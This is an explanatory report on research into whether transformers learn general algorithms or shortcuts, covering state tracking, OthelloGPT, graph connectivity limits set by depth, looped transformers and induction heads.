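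Counting doesn't work for the cups, because $x$ followed by $y$ has a different effect from $y$ followed by $x$. But a network can combine shuffles before it has worked out where any cup is. The pair $x, y$ always moves the first cup to the end. Doing that twice to ABC gives BCA and then CAB, the same result as the four separate steps. One layer can combine neighboring shuffles into pairs, the next can combine pairs into fours, and so on. If $h_{t,l}$ is the combined shuffle at position $t$ after layer $l$, then

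$$h_{t,l} = h_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\; h_{t,\,l-1},$$

where the shuffle on the left comes first. Each layer doubles the number of shuffles covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 inputs.

Liu and colleagues show that this works for every semiautomaton. The number of layers grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs $T$, and the width of the MLPs grows with the square of the number of states. Many semiautomata, called "solvable", can be split into simple counters and memory cells, and these need only a fixed number of layers, however long the input. Shuffles of three or four cups are solvable, but shuffles of five are not. For non-solvable semiautomata, no fixed number of layers is enough for all lengths at reasonable width and precision, unless the circuit classes $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ turn out to be equal.

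Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a set of networks, one for each sequence length $T$, whose number of layers grows more slowly than $T$. Each network must give exactly the right states for every sequence of its length.

A shortcut of this kind doesn't have to contain heuristics. A network could find the parity of 40 bits by counting the ones and looking up the count in a table with 41 entries, from 0 to 40. This would be right for all of the roughly one trillion possible sequences, but the table would have no entry for a longer sequence with 41 ones. A heuristic can be wrong even on a short, ordinary input. Combining shuffles in pairs could even count as a general algorithm by the definition used here, since it works at any length if there are enough layers.

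### What training finds

The theorems show that suitable weights exist but don't guarantee that training will find them. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. The table shows the best accuracy in 20 runs for five of the tasks, averaged over all positions in the sequence.

| Task | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
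| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking along a row of nine squares | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffles of four objects | 17.6% | 27.1% | 72.5% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| Shuffles of five objects, even ones only | 23.1% | 46.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shuffles of five objects | 11.8% | 19.7% | 51.8% | 97.2% | 99.9% |

So training can find shallow solutions, but not reliably. With two layers, the median run on parity reached only 83 percent accuracy. Each sequence has 100 positions, so an average accuracy of 99.9 percent could still mean a mistake in as many as one sequence in ten.

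Solvable tasks don't always need fewer layers in practice than non-solvable ones. Shuffles of four objects are solvable, but they needed more layers than even shuffles of five, which are not solvable. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) describes a similar gap between theory and training. Transformers handled longer inputs much better on one of two tasks with almost identical structure, and existing theories of what transformers can represent did not explain why.

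In the row-of-squares task, a walker moves left or right and stays put when it hits a wall. Liu and colleagues had designed a two-layer solution that finds the last time the walker was at a wall and then adds up the later moves. In a trained four-layer network, some attention heads focused on the last contact with a wall, which is some evidence of this method inside the network. The researchers did not try to identify the full method in any of their networks.

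To test parity on unusual inputs, the researchers trained models on 40-bit sequences in which ones and zeros were equally likely, then tested them on sequences with different shares of ones. The transformer's accuracy fell as the share moved away from half, even though the sequences were no longer than those in training, while an LSTM stayed at 100 percent. The transformer was also less accurate on sequences whose number of ones had rarely come up in training. These errors are consistent with a network that counts the ones and has learned only part of the table that converts counts into odd or even. But this is an inference from the errors, since the researchers did not locate a count inside the network.

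The network did worse on low counts than on high ones. Low counts came up often in training, because the network had to output the state after every bit, but they came mostly near the start of a sequence. In the test they could also come near the end. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training improved performance on low counts considerably, which suggests that the network's counting had depended on position.

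The transformer also failed on sequences of more than 40 bits, and shifting the positions helped but did not solve the problem. Training the model to write down each state before reading the next input, while biasing its attention toward recent tokens, did solve it. Writing down the states without this bias did not help on longer sequences, because the model could still use the same shortcut without relying on them. With both changes, the model applied the updates one by one, so it lost the speed of the shallow solution.

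### Two ways to combine shuffles

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for the method language models use to track a changing state. They trained language models, mostly Pythia-160M, on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. Each model had to give the order of the objects after every shuffle.

The researchers worked out beforehand what several possible methods would look like inside the model. In one test, they changed the first shuffle in a sequence, which changed the final order. They then restored one layer's original activity from the first position up to a later one and checked whether the original answer came back. If the model applies shuffles one by one, information about the first shuffle moves one position per layer. If it combines them in pairs, that distance doubles at each layer, and so does the stretch that has to be restored.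 The number of states that probes can read should likewise grow steadily if the model works one by one and double at each layer if it works in pairs.

Every model Li and colleagues examined showed the doubling pattern, and none showed signs of applying the shuffles one by one. Some models used what they call the associative algorithm, which combines neighboring shuffles. Others used a parity-associative algorithm, which first works out whether the whole sequence amounts to an odd or an even number of swaps. This rules out half of the possible orders, leaving three of the six for three objects. The model then chooses among the remaining orders by combining shuffles.

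Probes could read this parity from early layers in the parity-associative models, but only from the last layer, or not at all, in the associative models. Only the parity-associative models had early attention heads that focused on the odd shuffles. These signs rule out some methods, but Li and colleagues caution that a model with them could still differ from the idealized algorithm.

The parity step, which they describe as a heuristic, is not quite one as this report uses the term, because it is correct for every sequence and only leaves the answer incomplete. The choice among the remaining orders was less reliable. In the parity-associative models, parity stayed accurate on longer sequences than the full answer did.

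The associative models generally handled longer sequences better, but accuracy in both groups dropped steeply not far beyond the training length. If each of Pythia-160M's 12 layers doubled the number of shuffles combined, the model could handle 4,096 shuffles, so a lack of layers alone does not easily explain a failure soon after 100. The model may use several layers for each doubling. If it does not, even the associative models had not learned a general algorithm.

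Model size had little effect on which method a model learned. The model's design and starting weights mattered much more, as the next table shows for three objects.

| Model and earlier training | Method learned |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-2, with or without training on text | Roughly half of the models each way |
| Pythia, trained on text | Mostly associative |
| Pythia, random starting weights | Mostly parity-associative |
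| Either design, first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents with recurring topics | Associative |
| Either design, first trained to predict parity | Parity-associative |

In some cases, changing only the order of the training examples changed which method a model learned. Training pretrained Pythia models to predict parity first even switched them from the associative method to the other one. As a control, Li and colleagues first trained models to predict random tokens, which did not change the proportion of models that learned each method.

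They also tried training on short sequences before long ones, hoping that parity would be less useful on the short ones. Of five GPT-2 models, two became associative and three parity-associative, so the schedule had no obvious effect. After training on sequences of 25 shuffles, all five models were perfect at that length, but only the associative ones were also right on 50 shuffles before they had trained on any sequences that long.

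These results all come from small models trained on one artificial task. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested pretrained models, including closed frontier models, on four levels of state tracking. None was robust at the third level, which corresponds to program variables whose new values depend on their old ones.

### Separate solutions for separate lengths

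A network could also get every length in its training range right by learning each length separately. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by measuring whether training at one length reduces the number of examples a network needs at another. The tasks were computing remainders of sums and tracking shuffles of five objects, with sequences of up to 30 inputs. Recurrent networks shared what they learned across lengths. Transformers shared almost nothing, and training at one length sometimes made another harder to learn. Networks that shared more also did much better on lengths beyond their training range.

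Transformers therefore tended to learn a collection of solutions, each of which could be exact at its own length. This isn't inevitable, since some associative models generalized from 25 shuffles to 50.

Recurrence doesn't guarantee a general algorithm either. *The Automaton Underneath* (2026) examined simplified recurrent networks whose weights could represent the exact solution. The networks learned sequences of 32 inputs but failed on longer ones. The researchers then removed the pathway that adds a term to the network's state for each input, leaving only the part that multiplies the state. With this change, the networks learned the exact semiautomaton and were still correct on sequences of 512 inputs.

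The narrowest networks capable of the exact solution learned it even with the extra pathway in place. Switching the pathway off after training, without retraining, restored exact answers on longer sequences in 18 of 20 runs. So a network that fails on larger instances may still contain the general algorithm, with another component interfering with the algorithm's output.

### Legal moves in Othello

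Board games are a harder case because they have many possible states. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on lists of random legal moves in Othello to predict which moves are legal next. A player may move to an empty square if a straight or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces runs from it to one of the player's own. Those pieces then become the player's. Earlier work had shown that simple probes can read the whole board from the model's activity, although the model receives only the moves.

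*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report posted on an online forum, found many rules that the model uses to compute the board, each covering a small area. When a piece has just landed on A4 and the next two squares in the row, B4 and C4, are occupied, one rule pushes the model toward treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. This is wrong if B4 or C4 belongs to the other player, and in such cases the model reached the right board only in later layers. Across many games, its estimate of who owned a square often went up and down from layer to layer, as one would expect if imperfect rules were outweighing one another.

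The model then has to convert the board into legal moves. An Othello board has 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square. The researchers looked for neurons that switch on for one or more patterns that allow the same move. In layers 4 to 6, these neurons covered 75 percent of the patterns almost perfectly. Switching off pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5 percent on average, so each neuron has a small effect.

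In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) later described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 fairly well with short if-then rules. For each square, they switched off the neurons for one pattern. The model's probability of playing there fell about twice as much when that pattern made the move legal as when a different pattern did. The other neurons in the layer seem to take part in computations that short rules don't capture.

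Commenters on the forum post questioned whether these rules are evidence against an algorithm. One pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also checks squares one at a time. If a computer did all the checks at once, they would look like a mass of unrelated rules. The commenter suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the rules for every board size.

This is a good objection for legal moves. The 1,036 patterns all follow from one sentence of the rulebook, and the board size is fixed. A complete set of accurate pattern detectors would identify the legal moves on that board without error. It would not be a general algorithm, because a bigger board would need new detectors, but the training task doesn't require one.

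The objection is weaker for working out the board, because a rule that sometimes gives B4 to the wrong player is not a step in a correct program. Another commenter argued that the transformer may have no better option here. It only finishes working out the board after one move in a late layer, so the early layers for the next move can't use that result and have to work from unfinished guesses.

Combining moves in pairs would avoid the problem in principle, since six doublings cover the 60 moves of a game. But the width in the general theorem grows with the square of the number of states. With 64 squares and three possible contents for each, there could be as many as $3^{64}$ states, or about $3 \times 10^{30}$. The theorem therefore offers no practical alternative to the local rules, which already work very well. The model's top choice is illegal only about once in 10,000 predictions. The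 forum post suggests that these errors may come from rare positions, which would fit a heuristic bundle, but it does not examine them.

### Training a model to leave out the steps

A developer can also start with a model that applies updates one by one, writing down each state, and train it to stop writing the states. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, did this with counters, which keep the remainder of a running sum after division by a number $n$. They trained small transformers to write every state for 15 to 25 inputs, then removed the written states one at a time until only the final answer remained. Earlier work had used the same method for multiplication.

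Training on final answers alone failed, but training with all the states written out worked on both ordinary and unusual sequences. Training that gradually removed the written states often produced a model that answered ordinary sequences correctly without them, but much less often produced one that worked on unusual sequences. Within a single run, accuracy on unusual sequences fell as more states were removed.

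The unusual sequences contained more large numbers than the others but were not longer. For $n = 5$ and 25 inputs, a training sequence adds up to 50 on average and an unusual one to 80, a total that training sequences rarely reach. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that the written version needs only a small table for adding two numbers, while the direct version must find the remainder of a much larger total. That would be the same weakness that Liu and colleagues suspected in parity.

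A proof in the same paper fits this explanation. It shows that a simplified one-layer transformer, trained to compute the parity of a hidden subset of its input bits, is right on every possible input of the given length after the steps are gradually removed. But this model has the conversion from a count to odd or even built in, so it didn't have to learn the part that seems to fail in practice.

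Removing the written steps sometimes worked even in models with a single layer, and for a fixed number of weights, wider networks did better than deeper ones. This suggests that the models replaced the step-by-step procedure with a parallel shortcut instead of carrying out the steps layer by layer.

The drop in performance on unusual inputs was partly avoidable. Other models learned from a mixture of examples with many, few or no written steps, plus a token indicating how long the answer should be. These models could answer directly, and they did better on unusual sequences when prompted to write every step. Models trained with the gradual method did not improve when prompted this way.

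Counters with a prime $n$ were the hardest to internalize. Models succeeded less often with $n = 11$ and 13 than with 14, 15 and 16, even though the larger counters have more states. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that a network can use the Chinese remainder theorem to split a composite counter into smaller ones, such as a counter for 15 into one for 3 and one for 5. They prove that the MLP width needed for this grows with the sum of the prime-power factors of $n$, which is 8 for $n = 15$ and 11 for $n = 11$.

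However, this doesn't explain the result for 16. Its only prime-power factor is 16 itself, so by this measure it should be harder than 11 or 13. Networks may have another way to break up powers of two, or the difficulty may depend on something other than width.

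## How training problems beyond a network's depth produce a shortcut

Transformers that track shuffles often fail on sequences they have enough layers to handle, and why training missed the better solution is unclear. Ye and colleagues found a clearer case in graph connectivity. They worked out exactly how large a problem a simplified transformer can solve with a given number of layers, then showed that training on problems beyond that limit pushes it toward a shortcut.

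A graph is a set of nodes with links between some of them. Two nodes are connected if a path of links leads from one to the other, and the distance between them is the number of links on the shortest path. The task is to decide, for every pair of nodes, whether they are connected. The natural way to measure a problem's size is by the graph's diameter, the largest distance between any two connected nodes.

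### Finding paths by multiplying a matrix

The network receives a graph with $n$ nodes as an $n \times n$ adjacency matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if nodes $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if they are not. Ye and colleagues also set every diagonal entry to 1, which gives each node a link to itself, called a self-loop.

Multiplying the matrix by itself gives

$$(A^2)_{ij} = \sum_k A_{ik}A_{kj}.$$

Each term is 1 if one can step from $i$ to $k$ and then from $k$ to $j$, so the sum counts the two-step walks from $i$ to $j$. Likewise, $A^m$ counts walks of $m$ steps. The self-loops let a walk stay at a node for a step, so an entry of $A^m$ is positive exactly when the two nodes are at most $m$ links apart. Without self-loops, two neighbors on a chain would get a zero in $A^2$, because no walk of exactly two steps joins them.

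A general algorithm for connectivity is therefore to keep multiplying until no new positive entries appear. For the five-node chain 1–2–3–4–5, the first row of each matrix is as follows.

| Matrix | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $A$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $A^2$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $A^3$ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| $A^4$ | 9 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 1 |

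For their proofs, Ye and colleagues used a simplified design called the Disentangled Transformer. It has attention but no MLPs, and each layer appends its result to the running state instead of adding it. The state begins as $h_0 = [I, A]$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Layer $\ell$ then computes

$$h_\ell = \left[h_{\ell-1},\ \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(h_{\ell-1}W_\ell h_{\ell-1}^{\top}\right)h_{\ell-1}\right],$$

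where $W_\ell$ holds the layer's weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The part inside ReLU is a grid of attention scores, one for each pair of nodes. At the end, the network adds up all the $n \times n$ blocks of its state, and a positive total for a pair means "connected".

Suppose the network has one layer whose weight matrix is the identity. The attention scores are then $I + A^2$, so node 1 of the chain attends to node 3, because both are linked to node 2. The layer copies node 3's state, which includes its link to node 4, into node 1's. This multiplies $A^2$ by $A$, giving $A^3$. The final totals for node 1 are 3.6, 2.6, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. The network correctly connects node 1 to node 4, three links away, but misses its connection to node 5, four links away.

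### A failure that more layers did not fix

The researchers first trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 nodes, in which each possible link had an 8 percent chance of being present. They used a billion graphs, each only once. About $10^{57}$ such graphs are possible, so a network could not have done well on new ones by memorizing the training set.

The network was scored as correct on a graph only if it was right about every pair of nodes. By this standard, its accuracy was near-perfect on random graphs but almost zero on two separate chains of ten nodes and on two separate cliques of ten (groups in which every node is linked to every other).

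Adding layers and trying many training settings did not help. The graphs were small enough for two layers, which can handle distances of up to nine links. The ends of a ten-node chain are nine links apart, and any two nodes in a clique are one link apart.

### How far a given number of layers can reach

With identity weights, each layer triples the reach of the one before. If the state contains $A^m$, the attention scores contain $A^{2m}$, and multiplying by the state again gives $A^{3m}$. One layer reaches a distance of 3, and $L$ layers reach $3^L$. This proves that some set of weights solves every graph with diameter up to $3^L$.

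Ye and colleagues also proved that, for any nonnegative weights, the network makes a mistake on some graph of diameter $3^L + 1$, so $3^L$ is the exact depth capacity of this design. The proof has two cases, depending on whether any layer ever gives a positive attention score to two nodes in separate pieces of a graph.

Suppose that, in every layer, node $i$ can attend to node $k$ only if both states contain information about some common node. After $\ell - 1$ layers, each node's state contains information only about nodes within $3^{\ell-1}$ links, so $i$ can attend to $k$ only if they are at most $2 \cdot 3^{\ell-1}$ links apart. Node $i$ then copies information from $k$ about nodes at most $3^{\ell-1}$ links beyond $k$, so after layer $\ell$ its state contains information only about nodes within $3 \cdot 3^{\ell-1} = 3^\ell$ links. After all $L$ layers, two nodes that are $3^L + 1$ links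 apart therefore still have a score of zero.

Suppose some layer gives a positive score to two unconnected nodes in a graph. With nonnegative weights, later layers cannot cancel this score, so the final answer wrongly connects the two nodes. Only a limited number of other nodes contribute to the false score. We can therefore build a new graph that keeps those nodes and the links that contribute to the score, and arranges enough of the remaining nodes into a separate chain of diameter $3^L + 1$. The false connection survives, so the network fails on the new graph. The graph must have enough nodes to allow this construction, and a total of 9 is enough for one layer and 23 for two.

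Under the theorem, a network can answer "connected" for pairs beyond its capacity, but only if it also answers "connected" for some pairs with no path between them. If most distant pairs in the training graphs are connected, the network may make fewer errors this way.

Simplified networks with two and three layers reached the predicted limits when trained, although nothing in training kept their weights nonnegative. They were at least 99 percent accurate on pairs up to 9 and 27 links apart, respectively, and unreliable beyond that. Ordinary two-layer transformers also reached their limit at nine links. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, had found a similar mechanism in ordinary transformers trained on a related search task. Each layer enlarged the set of nodes identified as reachable from a given node, so the reach grew exponentially with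 the number of layers.

### A local part and a global part

The numbering of the nodes is arbitrary, so a network that has learned connectivity should treat all nodes alike. Ye and colleagues proved that if every layer does this and the weights are nonnegative, the weight matrix divides into $n \times n$ blocks that all have the form

$$aI + bJ,$$

where $J$ is a matrix of ones and $a$ and $b$ are numbers that can differ between blocks. The reason is that a block that favors no node must have a single value along its diagonal and a single value everywhere else. The simplified networks came close to this form in training, although nothing forced them to.

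The two terms do very different things. The identity term combines the states of nodes that have a neighbor in common, so it multiplies adjacency matrices:

$$A\,I\,A = A^2.$$

This is the local part of the weights, which carries out the general algorithm up to the network's capacity. The term with $J$ ignores which nodes are linked to which:

$$A\,J\,A = \mathbf{d}\,\mathbf{d}^{\top}, \qquad \text{so the score for nodes } i \text{ and } j \text{ is } d_i d_j.$$

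Here $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, the number of links it has, including the self-loop. This global part is a heuristic that treats two nodes as connected if both have many links. In later layers it uses similar totals, such as the number of longer walks that start at each node.

The heuristic often works on random graphs because nodes with many links tend to belong to the same large piece. About one in five nodes in the 20-node training graphs has no links to other nodes, and so is not connected to any of them. The next table shows why the heuristic fails on cliques and chains by comparing the product of degrees with the entry of $A^9$, the highest power that two layers can compute.

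| Pair of nodes | Connected? | Entry of $A^9$ | Product of degrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same clique of ten | Yes | 100,000,000 | 100 |
| Different cliques of ten | No | 0 | 100 |
| Two ends of one ten-node chain | Yes | 1 | 4 |
| Middle nodes of different chains | No | 0 | 9 |

Every node in the cliques has degree 10, so the heuristic has to classify either all the pairs as connected or none of them. On the chains, it even scores unconnected pairs higher than connected ones.

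The degree rule alone can't explain the near-perfect accuracy on random graphs. These graphs often contain two nodes linked only to each other, with an average of about three such pairs in every four graphs. The product of their degrees is 4. Pairing one of these nodes with a node of degree 5 elsewhere gives a product of 10, although the two are not connected. To get such cases right, the network must also use the links themselves.

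Ye and colleagues found a mixture of both parts in the weights of the simplified network. The evidence for the ordinary transformers is less direct. These transformers treat nodes almost alike and fail on graphs where a degree rule would fail, but the researchers did not trace a comparison of degrees inside them.

### Two phases of training

To follow the two parts over time, the researchers trained a simplified one-layer network on random eight-node graphs for about 10,000 steps. Both parts grew during roughly the first 200 steps. After that, the local part's share of the weights kept growing while the global part's share shrank.

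The gradient of the loss explains this change. In the analysis, the network converts a pair's score $z$ into a probability of being connected, $\phi = 1 - e^{-cz}$, with a fixed constant $c$. Let $D_{ij}$ be the rate at which the score of pair $i, j$ rises as the global part grows. This is never negative. The loss then changes at the rate

$$c\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\text{unconnected pairs}} D_{ij}\;-\sum_{\text{connected pairs}} \frac{1-\phi_{ij}}{\phi_{ij}}\,D_{ij}\right],$$

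where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training graphs. If this is positive, training shrinks the global part, and if it is negative, training enlarges it. The first sum is a penalty for connecting nodes in separate pieces. The second is a reward for raising the scores of connected nodes.

The reward for a connected pair shrinks as the network gives it a higher probability. At a probability of 0.1, the fraction is 9, so the pair outweighs eight unconnected pairs with the same $D_{ij}$. At 0.99, the fraction is about 0.01. Early in training, most connected pairs have low probabilities, so the reward is larger and the global part grows along with the local part. Once the network recognizes the easy pairs, their reward becomes small, but the penalty for false connections remains.

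The local part gives pairs beyond the network's capacity a score of zero however long training goes on. Only the global part can raise their probability, so the local part can't reduce the reward for strengthening the global part. A connected graph has no unconnected pairs and therefore no penalty, so training on one with a diameter above $3^L$ strengthens the global part. Training on a graph in several pieces, each within capacity, weakens the global part once the local part handles the connected pairs well.

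The local part does not have this conflict because it raises scores only within a piece. When the global part is zero, strengthening the local part therefore never increases the loss. What the network learns then depends on whether the global part's penalty or reward is larger on average over the training graphs.

### The conditions of the theorem

The formal result applies to the simplified architecture, with nonnegative weights that already have the form $aI + bJ$ in every block. The training graphs are random graphs with independent links, and some of them must be disconnected. The loss is a surrogate based on the probability formula above, chosen to make the gradient easy to analyze. Training uses the exact average over all such graphs instead of a sample, with a small penalty on large weights to ensure that training converges.

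If the penalty for the global part also exceeds the reward in every layer at the point where training settles, the global part must be exactly zero in every layer.

The theorem's result depends mainly on this last condition, which concerns the trained network as well as the data. The theorem therefore doesn't give the share of training graphs that must be within capacity. According to the paper's abstract, the outcome depends on whether most of them are, but something else must also matter for ordinary transformers. In the opening experiment, a count of the possible shortest paths shows that fewer than 18 percent of the random graphs have a diameter of ten or more. Most training graphs were therefore within the capacity of two layers, yet the network still failed on chains and cliques. Perhaps a minority of larger graphs is enough because the pairs that the local part can't reach contribute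 so much to the gradient.

The paper also concludes that a network whose global part is zero reaches its full capacity of $3^L$, but the proof does not establish this. Removing the global part guarantees that the network never connects nodes in separate pieces, but the local part could still be too weak to connect nodes at distances near that limit.

### Choosing training graphs by diameter

The analysis suggests fixing the problem by removing training graphs beyond the network's capacity. Ye and colleagues first tried this with the one-layer network, whose capacity is 3. When they trained it only on graphs with a diameter of at most 3, the local part came to make up nearly all of the weights, and the global part did not grow.

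They then compared networks trained on graphs with a maximum diameter of 2, 3 or 4, testing each network on graphs with two separate chains of size 2 or 3.

| Largest diameter in training | Result on separate chains |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | Learned the smaller size but failed on the larger one |
| 3 | Did well on both sizes |
| 4 | Struggled on both sizes and relied more on the global part |

The theory predicts the failure with a maximum of 4, because the network needs the global part to connect nodes four links apart. The failure with a maximum of 2 is different, because those graphs never require the network to connect nodes three links apart. They don't reward the shortcut more than the other graphs do.

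The five-node chain suggests how this could happen. With identity weights, node 1's score was 0.8 with the node two links away and 0.2 with the node three links away. If the constant $c$ gives the nearer node a probability of 90 percent, the farther one gets only 44 percent. Even a network that uses only the local part could therefore classify every pair in its training graphs with high confidence and still reject pairs that are one link farther apart.

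The best training set had graphs right up to the network's capacity and none beyond it. Training on problems beyond capacity produces the shortcut, but if all the problems are below capacity, the network does not learn to use its full range. If a developer can grade only easy problems, those problems may well be within the model's capacity, which helps to avoid the shortcut, but they may also be smaller than the largest ones the model could learn to handle.

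The limit does not have to be exact. In another experiment, the researchers mixed graphs from within and beyond capacity in different proportions. With a small share of node pairs beyond capacity, the simplified network was still perfect on separate chains. It stayed perfect as long as the local part made up more than about 90 percent of the weights' squared size, so a small global part can remain in the weights without changing any answers on these graphs.

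The remedy also worked on ordinary two-layer transformers. When the researchers repeated the opening experiment, training only on random graphs with a diameter of at most nine, the network generalized to the two separate chains and did better on the two cliques. It had the same design and number of layers as the network that failed, so the improvement came from the choice of training graphs.

All these test graphs had as many nodes as the training graphs, because the network's input has one column for each node. The experiments therefore test whether a network can handle unusual graphs and long paths, but not graphs with more nodes. Selecting the data also required knowing each graph's diameter and the network's capacity. The diameter of a small graph is easy to compute, but nobody knows how to calculate the equivalent of either quantity for most tasks that people give to language models.

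### Running the same layer more times

Unlike a network with separate weights for each layer, a looped transformer can gain capacity after training, because it applies one layer repeatedly and the user can choose how many times. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (October 2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues studied what happens when such a network, trained on small connectivity problems, runs for extra loops on larger ones.

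As in the work of Ye and colleagues, each loop triples the number of steps along the graph. After $t$ loops, the state is

$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\left(P^{3^t} - E\right).$$

Here $P$ is a version of the adjacency matrix scaled so that each row sums to 1, and $E$ is a matrix whose entries are all $1/N$ for a graph of $N$ nodes. The weights determine $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is exactly 1, the network computes a pure power of $P$ and can run for as many loops as the graph requires. If $\gamma$ is below 1, each loop also moves the state toward $E$, which treats every pair of nodes alike. This is the same kind of global influence that connected nodes in separate cliques.

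A bias too small to matter in training can become serious when the network runs more loops. With $\gamma = 0.99$, three loops preserve 88 percent of the information specific to the graph, but six loops preserve less than 3 percent.

Yang and colleagues prove that the $\gamma$ learned in training depends on how much of the problem remains unsolved after the training loops. If any error remains, $\gamma$ is below 1. The network then works only within a limited range of loop counts, because too few loops leave distant nodes unconnected and too many create false connections. For example, they trained a network with three loops on graphs made of eight separate four-node chains, then tested it on two separate 16-node chains. It was perfect with six loops but failed with too few or too many.

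These results suggest a less sharp boundary between learning the algorithm and learning the shortcut. Three loops allow 27 steps along the graph, far more than a four-node chain requires, but training still left a small bias. The network in this design has to match a specific number for each pair, not just produce a positive one, and 27 steps are too few to match it exactly. For the same reason, three loops were not enough for the 16-node chains, even though their ends are only 15 links apart.

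The share of harder training graphs also has a gradual effect. If harder graphs appear with probability $\varepsilon$, one of the limits on the guaranteed number of extra loops grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Reducing their share from 1 percent to 0.01 percent would roughly double this limit. Training with more loops would reduce the bias, but it can make the network harder to train. With the same starting weights and amount of compute, networks with up to four loops reached the best solution, while networks with six or eight barely improved.

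The theory assumes linear attention, symmetric starting weights and training on the full distribution of graphs. It supports the view that unsolved training problems leave a harmful global bias, but it does not show that larger transformers with ordinary attention behave the same way.

### Other ways to search a graph

Depth capacity depends on how the network produces its answer. The networks discussed so far had to judge all pairs of nodes at once. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026), the network searches for a path by writing one move at a time. It uses depth-first search, which follows links to unvisited nodes and turns back at dead ends. Two layers can do this search exactly, however long the path is, because the written moves record where the search has been.

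Extra layers let the network look further ahead before it chooses a move. Ma and Sojoudi describe networks with $k \geq 3$ layers that can check whether a branch leads to the target within $1 + 2^{k-3}$ links, which is 2 links with three layers and 9 with six. They also prove that a two-layer network trained on suitably chosen examples learns depth-first search and applies it to graphs that were not in training. The examples are symmetric, so that no node has a special role.

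Separate chains can also be hard for reasons unrelated to path length. Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, trained four-layer transformers on pairs of nodes from one fixed graph, each labeled by whether the first node can reach the second. The input didn't list the graph's links, so the transformers had to store what they learned about the graph in their weights. They did well on grids whose links all point toward increasing coordinates. In such a grid, one node can reach another exactly when none of its coordinates is larger, so a network can solve the task by learning a position for each node and comparing positions, without following any path.

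Graphs with many separate chains don't allow such a simple comparison, and the transformers struggled with them. Larger graphs with the same number of chains helped more than larger networks did. So a failure on separate chains doesn't by itself show that a network was trained on problems beyond its depth. The study by Ye and colleagues has stronger evidence, since changing only the range of training diameters changed the result.

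*Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) reports a similar-looking result in language models trained by reinforcement learning on math problems with five levels of difficulty. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did better on level 4 problems after training only on levels 1 to 3 than after training on all five. The smaller number of problems doesn't explain the improvement, because training on a random selection of the same size from all levels gave worse results than training on the full set. But the experiment measures only accuracy, so it doesn't show that the model learned a shortcut from the hardest problems. It may have received little useful feedback from them because it rarely solved them.

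## How variety and imbalance in training data select a solution

In the graph experiments of Ye and colleagues, the network learned the shortcut because some training problems were too large for it. A network can also learn a shortcut when every problem is small enough for it, if the training problems are too similar. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) studies a copying task simple enough to analyze how much variety a network needs to learn the general algorithm instead.

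### Two ways to find the answer

Each sequence in the task contains a special symbol, the trigger, twice. The symbol after the first trigger also comes after the second, and the network has to predict it. In the sequence k m f # b d p h #, the trigger is # and the answer is b.

One solution is an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. It gives the right answer wherever the two triggers are. Interpretability researchers first described these heads in language models, where they help continue earlier patterns in the text.

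The other solution, the positional shortcut, ignores the trigger. In the training data, the filler before the first trigger is always as long as the filler between the first answer and the second trigger. If each stretch of filler has $\ell$ tokens, the second trigger is at position $T = 2\ell + 3$ and the answer is at the midpoint, position $\ell + 2 = (T+1)/2$. In the example, $\ell$ is 3, so the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer is at position 5. A network can learn to look at position 5 whenever it has reached position 9.

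The two solutions give different answers when the stretches have different lengths. In the sequence k # b m f d p h #, the second trigger is still at position 9, but b is at position 3. The induction head copies b, and the positional shortcut copies f.

The shortcut is right on every training sequence, however many values of $\ell$ the training data contain. Variety can therefore matter only by changing how strongly training builds each solution.

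### The max-sum ratio

Kawata and colleagues measure variety with the max-sum ratio. Treat $\ell$ as the distance between the triggers, and let $q_\ell$ be the share of training sequences with that distance. Then

$$R = \frac{\max_\ell\; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

If every sequence has the same distance, the numerator and denominator are equal, so $R$ is 1. If the distances 10 to 19 are equally common, the largest term is 0.1/10 = 0.01 and the terms add up to about 0.072, so $R$ is about 0.14. A lower ratio means more variety, but the ratio also depends on how long the distances are.

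| Equally common distances | Max-sum ratio |
| --- | --- |
| 3 only | 1.00 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.34 |
| 10 to 19 | 0.14 |
| 100 to 109 | 0.10 |

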